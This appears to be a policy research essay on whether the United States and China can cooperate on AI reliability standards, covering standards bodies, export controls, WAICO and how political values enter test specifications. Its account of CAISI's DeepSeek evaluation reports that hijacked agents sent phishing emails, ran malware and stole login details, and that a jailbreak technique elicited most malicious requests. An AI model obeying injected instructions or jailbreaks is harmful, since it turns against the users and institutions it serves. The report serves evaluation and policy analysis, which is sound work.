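The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose Wi-Fi security system was chosen over China's WAPI, gives one vote to each engineer in some projects and one to each company or other organisation in others. Countries have no votes, so a Chinese company can propose a standard, help write it and vote on it without going through its government. In 2023 IEEE published a standard for testing the robustness of image recognition services.

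ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Governments are its full members, and companies can join with fewer rights. Its approval rules depend on whether a text has consequences for policy or regulation.

| Body | Who votes | What a text needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| **SC 42** | One national standards body per country | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
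| **IEEE** | Engineers or organisations, depending on the project | Three quarters of ballots returned, and three quarters of yes-or-no votes in favour |
| **ITU-T** | Governments, with companies taking part in approving routine texts | No government at the meeting opposed on policy matters, and no more than one opposed on routine ones |

ITU-T gives a rival government the most protection because a single government can block a text on policy, but this also makes obstruction easy. IEEE gives governments the least control and may suit companies that want a common test for commercial reasons. SC 42 gives governments more control than IEEE but less than ITU-T. ISO lists IEEE and the ITU among the organisations that have a formal link with SC 42 and can see its documents, so experts can carry a proposal from one body to another.

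### TC260 and CAISI

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes many of the country's AI safety standards. Chinese national standards are mandatory if their number begins with GB and recommended if it begins with GB/T. Sheehan describes a system in which regulators require companies to register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the accompanying technical standards. A company that needs to pass a regulator's review has a strong reason to follow the relevant standard, even if it is only recommended.

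In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. Foreign companies will want to know how closely these follow international standards.

China's adoption of international standards has so far varied by subject. A 2021 national plan aimed to turn more than 85 percent of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025, across all fields and counting texts that China had modified. In AI, China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, without changes in 2024. But it published its own AI vocabulary in 2022, the same year ISO/IEC published one. TC260's requirements for generative AI services, which took effect as a national standard in November 2025 and cover what content a model may generate, aren't based on an ISO/IEC text. These examples don't establish a rate of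 adoption, but they suggest that China readily adopts international texts on engineering and management, and writes its own where the state has particular demands about a system's behaviour.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the American standards institute. The Commerce Department gave it that name in June 2025 and made it the main government contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing. CAISI has since drafted best practices for automated benchmark tests, and in February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of how to evaluate AI.

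Neither CAISI nor TC260 votes in SC 42, although they look like natural partners. ANSI represents the United States there and takes advice from a committee that includes government experts among its members. China prepares its positions for SC 42 in a separate national committee on AI, while TC260 is the counterpart of SC 27, JTC 1's subcommittee on information security. SC 42 has had to set up a special group several times to coordinate with SC 27. If CAISI and TC260 agreed on a form for reporting failures, each would still have to persuade its own national body before SC 42 could vote on it. They could instead use the form themselves without a vote, which would be quicker but would leave out every other country.

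### Export controls in the meeting room

In May 2019 the Commerce Department added the Chinese company Huawei to the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to named foreign organisations. IEEE, based in the United States, responded by barring Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals but still let them attend standards meetings. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, suspended its contacts with part of IEEE. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the department clarified that the rules did not require it.

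Standards work itself was harder to exempt from the export rules. An engineer who explains a design to a committee also explains it to any company in the room that is on the US Entity List, and the law can treat that as an export. Some American companies held back from meetings that Huawei attended, which gave Huawei more influence in them. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei to develop standards.

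That exemption did not cover Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek, which the department had added to the Entity List in October 2019. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to all listed organisations and to some software, and in July 2024 it widened the exemption again. It made these changes through interim rules, which take effect before the department has considered public comments. American participation therefore depends on an exemption that officials created to protect American influence and can revise if they decide that it helps China more.

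Politics also affects what delegates say in meetings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed American officials to counter authoritarian influence in standards bodies, and cited Chinese companies' efforts to shape standards for facial recognition. It did not tell Americans to leave these bodies. A delegate with those instructions could still agree on a definition of robustness, but would have less reason to support a Chinese proposal on its technical merits.

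### Whether China misuses the process

Behind such instructions is the charge that China uses international standards to gain an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues write, for example, that World Trade Organization rules give Chinese actors cover to impose ITU standards on foreign companies in China, although Chinese actors largely pushed those standards through and benefit from them. The rules require countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, so that they cannot favour their own companies with special national ones.

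They nevertheless conclude that misuse by Chinese actors is more the exception than the rule, and that the most influential bodies still work well. They base this on earlier research and give no count of cases. Cases would be hard to count because every company that joins a standards committee hopes its own technology will be adopted. Misuse would have to mean something more, such as voting as ordered or submitting proposals only to delay a rival.

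There is some evidence that Chinese companies face pressure to vote as a bloc. In 2018 Chinese internet users attacked the computer maker Lenovo for having once backed an American company's technology over Huawei's in a vote on the 5G mobile standard. Lenovo's founder responded that Chinese companies should stand together. Companies that saw this would be less likely to vote against Huawei. But Lenovo had used its own judgement in the original vote, so the bloc was less solid than critics assumed.

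Another Chinese proposal failed after WAPI. In 2019, Huawei and its partners proposed a new design for the internet's basic protocols at the ITU, but opposition from American and European participants kept it from becoming a standard. Chinese nationals have led all three main international bodies (ISO from 2015 to 2017, the ITU from 2015 to 2022 and the IEC from 2020 to 2022), but they were unable to push such proposals through. These failures fit Bucknall and colleagues' finding better than they fit the charge, though a contested proposal that fails attracts more attention than a favourable detail that passes in a long technical text.

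American proposals have met distrust as well. The US National Security Agency asked ISO and the IEC to standardise two of its encryption methods, Simon and Speck. Experts from several countries, including American allies, suspected that the agency might know how to break them, because it had earlier promoted a random number generator that most experts came to believe contained a backdoor. The committee dropped both methods in 2018, although nobody proved that they had a hidden weakness.

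Reliability standards offer less room for this kind of harm than encryption standards do. A hidden flaw in a cipher can expose everyone's secrets, but a poorly chosen test mainly produces misleading scores, which other laboratories can detect by running different tests. A country is more likely to gain an advantage by getting its own test method adopted, as in the game with two test methods. Bucknall and colleagues also consider standards relatively safe to work on with a rival because they mostly record what all sides already know. They suggest a common definition of an AI incident, which would let countries compare their own records.

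### The network of institutes

According to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety" and describes work very close to measuring reliability.

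*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is still not a member, though in 2025 it set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to institutes like AISI.

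The members completed their first joint guidance for outside testers in 2026 and met in Seoul that year. The guidance explains how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance a model is capable of, and keep records of each run. It covers much of what an American and a Chinese laboratory would need to understand each other's reports. The members plan to address AI agents next.

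The guidance builds on CAISI's draft practices, so an American text has shaped what ten members recommend. Any country ordinarily seeks this kind of influence from standards. Chinese laboratories can read and follow the guidance, but they had no part in writing it. A Chinese regulator may be reluctant to require a method that the United States designed and China could not amend.

Secrecy is one reason China might remain outside the network. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Members already have to decide which details to keep from the public, and if China joined, they would also have to decide what to keep from one another. Reliability tests raise this problem less often, so members could discuss them with Chinese experts in a separate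 meeting even if the network never admitted China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to which the United States does not belong. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined. Members include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy has joined. Kenya is the only country that belongs to both this organisation and the network of institutes.

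Any state can join the organisation, and a council of members will make its decisions. It is not yet fully operating. In November 2026, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement, as reported in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

It is unclear how much WAICO will do on standards. President Xi hoped in November 2025 that it would bring cooperation on technological standards, according to a Xinhua report carried by Fudan University. The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. But SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the priorities as training and access for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and support for the United Nations. SESEC, which follows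 Chinese standards for European standards bodies, considers it an open question whether WAICO will become genuinely plural or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

Members could adopt Chinese standards without a vote. A country that receives Chinese models, training and technical advice will probably test those models the way its advisers do. If China had already adopted ISO/IEC's methods, they could spread the same way, which gives Americans a practical reason to want Chinese experts active in SC 42.

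Some members also suspect that safety rules could exclude them. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A reliability standard written only by countries with leading AI companies would draw the same complaint, especially if it required expensive tests.

### The Paris Call

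Neither rival government signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta also did not sign it.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies, and says others could still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on both lists, so three leading American developers accepted commitments that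 their own government did not.

The declaration's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by common technical standards. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, keep test methods in a shared public repository, and work towards shared incident categories. These plans resemble the reporting format and incident categories that supporters recommend for the United States and China, but they focus mainly on misuse and loss of control rather than everyday errors. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA criticised it as too weak.

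The declaration recognises that the network of institutes can help make test results comparable, but it does not assign the technical standards to any body. If the signatories take that work to SC 42, the United States and China will both have a vote on it, but if they leave it to the network, the United States will help write the standards without China.

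## Whether technical agreement can be kept apart from disputes over values

Engineers from rival states can agree on how to count a system's failures without agreeing on what a failure is. The fourth premise of the case for starting with reliability is that states can agree on reliability without agreeing on values. This premise holds for many machines, but it is doubtful when two governments want opposite things from the same machine.

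### How values enter a specification

The objection to separating technical agreement from disputes over values is that testers judge reliability against a specification of what the system should do, and for many uses that is a question of values. Two governments can therefore agree on how to run a test and still disagree about which results are failures.

Suppose that an American and a Chinese laboratory each ask the same chatbot 100 times what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters. Both laboratories record 100 refusals. The failure rate is zero under a Chinese specification that requires a refusal, but 100 percent under an American specification that requires an accurate answer.

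Improving the chatbot by one specification makes it worse by the other. Suppose an earlier version refused only 80 times in 100 and otherwise answered accurately.

| Version | Refusals in 100 attempts | Failure rate if it should refuse | Failure rate if it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier** | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| **Current** | 100 | 0% | 100% |

The same is true of robustness. If the chatbot still refuses when users reword the question or ask it in French, it performs well under the first specification but badly under the second.

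Real models behave much like this one. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen, a widely used Chinese model, as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

A controller that has to keep the pressure in a boiler below 10 bar raises few such problems. Engineers from both countries can read the same gauge, and neither government wants the boiler to explode. The two countries could still disagree about the safety margin. Shutting down at 8 bar is safer than shutting down at 9.5, but it loses more production. How much production to give up for safety is a question of values, but each country can choose its own margin and use the same pressure records to check it.

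Many tasks for AI agents raise mainly technical questions rather than disputes over values, because no government benefits when an agent double-books a meeting or deletes a database. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. The same product may answer one question about a drug dose and another about a politically disputed massacre, so negotiators would have to classify its tasks separately.

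### What China's standards put together

China's standards for generative AI cover political content and reliability in the same document. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight involve content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violate other people's rights, such as privacy.

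The last two risks, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information or industrial control. Content is inaccurate if it grossly contradicts "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and unreliable if it contains no gross error but cannot help the user.

The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025), keeps all 31 risks and requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers contain none of them. A medical chatbot's answer counts as one failure in that percentage whether it gives useless advice or calls for overthrowing the state.

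The rules for choosing test questions give much less weight to unreliable answers than to violations of socialist core values. A company must write at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk under socialist core values or discrimination and at least 20 for each other risk. A bank of 2,000 could therefore include only 40 questions, or 2 percent, on inaccurate and unreliable content. A medical chatbot that failed all of these and no others would score about 98 percent on a random sample and pass. A chatbot that failed every question on socialist core values, which make up at least 400 of the 2,000, would score 80 percent or less and fail.

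Both documents also have a separate clause on reliability, but it sets no pass mark. It requires companies to improve the format of answers and the share of valid content so that the service is more helpful. Reliability in this sense is closer to usefulness than to consistency, so an American and a Chinese expert who both promised to improve "reliability" might work on different things.

TC260's 2024 document has a more exact test for refusals. The company writes one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, then draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

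The company decides whether a question about Tiananmen belongs with those its model should refuse or those it should answer, but it has an obvious reason to guess what the regulator wants, so this part of the specification is partly unwritten. But the procedure itself is neutral. An American laboratory could use two such samples and the same arithmetic to check that a model refuses to help build a bomb but explains how to kill weeds.

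A Chinese and an American engineer could also agree on many of the standard's other clauses. Under GB/T 45654, companies should look for backdoors, monitor for attempts to hijack a model, keep backups and repeat safety assessments after important updates, none of which requires a view on socialism. Many of the listed risks are also familiar in the United States, including sex discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. The standard mainly targets public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, so it has little bearing on a boiler controller.

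The evidence from China's standards is mixed. Chinese regulators treat political content and reliability as parts of one subject and combine them in a single score, but they wrote most of the technical requirements as separate clauses that another country could adopt without the rest.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in the titles of both standards, can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' English title for the standard begins "Basic security requirements", but CSET's translators preferred "safety" because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

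*Anquan* also has a political use in the phrase "content security". *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, defines this as preventing AI from producing politically sensitive or ideologically undesirable content. It describes content security as Beijing's historical priority but finds that Chinese leaders now pay attention to a wider range of dangers.

This difference affects how models are tested for chemical weapons risks. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a benchmark from CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, placed hazardous chemicals under content security, along with gambling and pornography. The benchmark tested what the model's text contained. In American documents, the test was how much easier AI would make it to build a weapon, compared with existing tools such as the internet. A model that repeats a dangerous formula from a public textbook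 could fail the Chinese test and pass the American one.

Delegates who agree to cooperate on "AI safety" may thus have different projects in mind, even with a good interpreter. They can learn of this problem from the glossary produced by the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. But an agreement that specifies tests, such as measuring the share of attempts in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent, depends much less on how anyone translates *anquan*.

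### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US government has also reported technical faults and political content together, in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so any filters on the company's online service did not affect the results, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

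Three of the findings concerned security and political content:

- **Hijacking.** Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests. The American models responded to 8 percent.
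- **Chinese government narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that the narrative test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. A fourfold difference can sound larger than the underlying rates. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 matched party narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

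Agent hijacking is a failure under either country's specification. A Chinese bank whose agent emails passwords to a thief would object for the same reason as an American bank. Jailbreaking is nearly as clear a failure when the request is for malware. The third finding depends on a specification that Beijing rejects, since Chinese regulators would count many of the same answers as correct.

CAISI measured the three properties separately, but American officials drew a single political conclusion from them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that described Chinese models as "easier to subvert" and more likely to push party narratives, as if these were the same fault. Chinese engineers who wanted to fix the hijacking problem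 would have had to cite a document that their government could dismiss as propaganda.

Some answers in a test like this are false regardless of anyone's values. If a model denies that an event took place when good evidence shows that it did, the denial is a factual error, not a difference in values. But the two governments would not accept the same evidence, so their political dispute would reappear as a dispute about facts.

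Other tests of political content have a standpoint built in. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. He counted an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it described the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A Chinese official could accept the scores but regard a lean towards China as a merit. The results also varied among Chinese models. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation from the United Nations and others. The specification in China's standards therefore does not reliably predict what every Chinese model will say.

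CAISI repeated the political test once, in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The evaluation listed a "CCP alignment score" next to ordinary capability scores. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of CCP talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and it called the Chinese-language version highly censored. A Chinese regulator might instead object to the low agreement in English.

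In 2026 CAISI published assessments of Chinese models that included no political test. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capability, hijacking and safeguards, and reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. CAISI may have narrowed these reports to save time or because officials had become more worried about cyberattacks, but they show that a government laboratory can leave the political questions out of its assessments.

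The two later evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM models also contain some of the best evidence for the fourth premise. Before relying on its own results for V4 Pro, CAISI checked that it had set up the model correctly by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It did the same with GLM-5.2. An American government laboratory and two Chinese companies could get matching results on the same test, without any agreement between their governments, because the answers to the science questions are not in political dispute.

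A report with no political questions can still serve a political purpose. In August 2026, Just Security published an essay by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, who recalled that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but that the results sat for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. The essay calls for faster government testing of Chinese models and connects such tests with restrictions on Chinese AI. If a bad score can lead to a ban, a Chinese company has reason to distrust even a fair test.

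### American rules about values

American requirements also cover how models handle disputed subjects. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models must be historically accurate and objective, and must acknowledge uncertainty. The second forbids developers to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one.

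Many people who agree that a model should be accurate would disagree about when it is neutral. If a model mentions racial discrimination in an answer about housing, one person may see the answer as complete and another may see it as partisan. A test for neutrality would need examples of acceptable answers, and whoever wrote them would have to take a side in some of these disagreements.

The order is much narrower than China's standards. It applies only to what the government buys, so a company can still sell the public a model with any political outlook. It also set no pass mark and directed officials to let suppliers meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations. Still, both countries write values into their requirements for AI, so an American delegation could not truthfully tell a Chinese one that only China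 does so.

In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework. The NIST definition of reliability that Siddiqui and colleagues compared with Chinese documents comes from that framework, but the instruction did not concern the definition. An administration can therefore change the values in a technical document without changing its account of reliability, as supporters of the fourth premise would predict.

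### When a system works too well

Facial recognition presents a different problem, because two sides can agree on the specification and still disagree about reliability. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the ITU. Human-rights advocates objected that such standards could help surveillance spread, particularly in developing countries that adopt ITU texts as policy, and that few human-rights experts attended the meetings.

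Nobody in this dispute wanted facial recognition software to confuse one person with another. Critics of surveillance also have reason to want fewer false matches, which can send the police to the wrong door. But people the police are looking for because of their religion are safer when the software fails to identify them. A standard that makes the software more reliable harms them, even if everyone agrees on how to measure a match.

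NIST has for years run a public test of facial recognition software, and Chinese companies such as Yitu have entered it. They did not have to accept American views on surveillance to take part, but they could use a good score on the American test to sell their products to buyers that included police forces.

Content filters are also hard to separate from disputes over values. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* suggests that the two countries discuss filters and other external safeguards, because these reveal little about how a model works inside. But a better method for recognising requests about nerve agents could also help a censor recognise requests about a banned protest. China's censors already have long experience with filters, so general discussions might help them little. The concern would be greater if American engineers supplied working software.

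Technical agreement can mostly be kept apart from disputes over values for boilers, meeting schedulers and hospital software, because their users benefit when they work. Negotiators can limit such disputes by starting with these systems, and by asking who gains from greater reliability as well as whether the two sides agree on the test.

### What 44 documents have in common

The most systematic evidence for the fourth premise is the comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, which found strong overlap between China and the United States on poor reliability. They chose documents written for domestic audiences and left out international declarations, where governments have more reason to sound agreeable. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, on AI risks and how to govern them.

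Two authors then independently judged how far the countries overlapped on each subject and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They rated the overlap "strong" when most or all of the material showed that the two sides understood a risk in the same way. They also found that Chinese authorities had gone beyond general statements. The industry ministry had named reliability as a subject for standards, and one Chinese standard on machine learning required specific reliability tests.

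These are strengths, since summit speeches would have been much easier to collect. But the judgements depended on the researchers' expertise, and they did not calculate how often different coders would have classified the same passage the same way. The finding on reliability is based on NIST's framework, so Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order affects it less.

A larger limitation is that the shared definition does not specify what a system must do. The comparison found only moderate overlap in the content of tests. Both countries wanted standardised evaluations before and after a model's release, but American documents gave more attention to dangerous capabilities, while Chinese evaluations gave more to politically sensitive content.

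This pattern, with more agreement on the concept than on what to test for, is close to what one would expect from the specification argument. Consistent with this, Siddiqui and colleagues recommended technical talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, through ISO or a new forum, but largely limited to the safety of commercial products. They also cautioned that the areas of common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

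### Leaving the pass mark to each state

Supporters have a good reply to the specification argument, which is that each country can set its own pass mark for a shared test, as with failure rates. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* proposes something similar for the most extreme risks. It concedes that different legal and cultural frameworks will lead the two sides to interpret risk differently, and recommends that they cooperate on how to look for dangers instead of on what they find. Its main reason is secrecy, since each side could discuss how to organise a test without revealing its best attacks or dangerous biological knowledge. Separating methods from findings also avoids many disputes over values.

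The reply works well for the boiler's safety margin. It can even work for the Tiananmen question if the laboratories report the refusal rate without calling it a failure rate. Washington could then require a low rate and Beijing a high one. They would still disagree, but a company or a third country could see how the model behaves.

Third countries have a practical interest in such reports. *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examined China-linked models from ten companies in several languages. It found that chatbots built on Chinese models expose users to more official Chinese narratives, and warned that Europeans might not know where the models came from. Sweden can want chatbots to be labelled with that information even while the dispute between Washington and Beijing remains unsettled.

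Technical agreement is harder to separate from disputes over values when a test needs an answer key. Suppose a factual test has 1,000 questions, and the Chinese and American governments disagree about the correct answer to 50 of them. A model answers 930 of the other 950 correctly and gives the Chinese government's preferred answer to all 50. It scores 98 percent with the Chinese key and 93 percent with the American one. The two countries' laboratories would then disagree about the model's score before anyone had chosen a pass mark.

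They could drop the 50 questions and report a score of 97.9 percent on the rest. That would be sensible for a medical or engineering test, which might lose no questions. But in a test of general knowledge, it would remove the subjects where users most need to know whether they can trust the model, and a buyer who saw only the final score might think the test had covered them.

A useful report also has to state what the tester counted as a failure. A Chinese company reporting on political questions would have to disclose which ones its model should refuse. Beijing is unlikely to allow this, because a public list of forbidden questions would draw attention to the subjects that the censors want people to forget. The company could publish its results for coding and arithmetic and keep the political results within China, but only if the parts of the model that handle them do not affect each other.

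Evidence on that last condition is mixed. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that an open DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uighurs in China. A second model, built from the first, answered that the state had held Uighurs in "internment-type facilities". Developers can therefore change at least some of a model's political answers and still use the underlying technology.

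A study by the security company CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek's models were more likely to write flawed code when the prompt mentioned something Beijing considers politically sensitive, especially a repressed minority, according to a summary by FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing. FDD interprets this as the model following the party line. The finding does not establish intent, and the flaws could be an accidental side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects.

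Both governments would call insecure code a failure. But a joint coding test would miss this fault if it left out politically sensitive prompts, and including them would require a Chinese laboratory to enter slogans that its government suppresses.

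## Whether shared reliability work strengthens the rival

The case for starting with reliability assumes, as its fifth premise, that shared work does not give the rival a decisive gain. Yet each government might be glad if the other's military kept writing insecure code, even though both would call such code a failure. The main objection is that unreliability limits how much a country can use its AI, especially in war. A commander who expects a drone to attack the wrong vehicle will not use it, so anyone who helps fix the fault also helps the rival deploy the drone.

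### Seatbelts and brakes

In January 2025, RAND compared sharing AI safety work with Chinese organisations to giving them "seatbelts and brakes", which could also help them "drive faster and more dangerously". China might become a more formidable competitor. It might put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems, where a fault could start a crisis. Or it might come to depend on AI in places where an accident could spread beyond its borders.

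American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. According to RAND, they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk.

Whether a reliability fix reduces accidents depends on how much more the military then uses the system. Suppose a military flies 1,000 missions a year with an AI system that has a serious accident on 1 mission in 100, which means ten accidents a year. A shared fix cuts the rate to 1 in 500. If the military flies as often as before, it has two accidents a year. If its commanders trust the improved system enough to fly 10,000 missions, it has 20 accidents, and its successful missions rise from 990 to 9,980. The fix reduces accidents only if use grows less than fivefold. Nobody has published figures like these for a real military, so the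 size of the effect is unknown.

RAND also argues that many safety methods can directly improve capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This method can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as support for freedom and equality. Developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.

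These examples are a better argument against sharing research than against sharing standards, since none of them involves a definition or a way of counting failures. RAND prefers non-technical subjects, such as "red lines" for dangerous behaviour and how to run a safety institute, but concedes that some of these could have the seatbelt effect too. It also expects the United States to learn from China, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

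### Chinese military writers on unreliable AI

The objection is strongest if unreliability holds a rival's military back, a question that Imbrie and Kania left open in 2019. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) provides some of the best public evidence for China. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of those 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12.

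The writers described current AI systems as unreliable, fragile and unstable. They doubted that the systems could cope with changing battlefield conditions, and warned that an enemy could fool neural networks with specially designed inputs. One article stated that AI's limited reliability could make it harder to use in military settings, and at least one expert explicitly urged caution. If commanders share these doubts, making Chinese systems more dependable would remove one of their reasons for restraint.

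The same writing also supports the case for cooperation. Some of the authors feared that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely, kill civilians or hit friendly forces. American supporters of cooperation make much the same argument. The authors still did not oppose military AI, which they generally saw as China's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent.

A shared standard would not address many of the obstacles the writers listed. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and some of its military data exists only on paper. The writers also complained about sensors and communications. However, they considered the PLA's standards, testing and evaluation too weak, and the proposal would have the two countries discuss similar subjects. A test for hospital software would not show how a targeting system behaves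 when an enemy jams its signals, but a PLA laboratory could use the same statistical methods to count failures in both.

Bresnick cautions that the articles' authors may not know about the PLA's most advanced systems and that censorship may have shaped what they published. The articles also predate most of today's models. More recent work suggests the worries persist. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that Chinese theorists who predict a large role for AI in war also acknowledge that data can be unreliable and that machines might act beyond human control. Yuan (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, cites newer Chinese articles on subjects such as generative AI in warfare and notes that the PLA has set 2035 as an important milestone.

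A military with a deadline may field systems that its own experts distrust, so the worries expressed in the published articles don't show whether PLA commanders would hold such systems back.

### Four risks in four kinds of work

How much a rival gains also depends on what the two sides do together. Bucknall and colleagues applied their four risks of cooperation to four areas of technical safety work, with these results:

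| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advances AI everywhere** | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if they record known methods | Possible, because tools have many uses | Unlikely, except indirectly |
| **Helps the rival more** | Possible if it uncovers new facts about a model | Minimal | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it reveals how to get the best from a model |
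| **Exposes secrets** | Possible through inspections | Avoidable | Possible if it builds on national systems | Depends on the subject |
| **Creates openings for harm** | Hidden backdoors | None directly, though states may steer the rules | Backdoors and misuse of computers | Few from shared questions, more from joint access |

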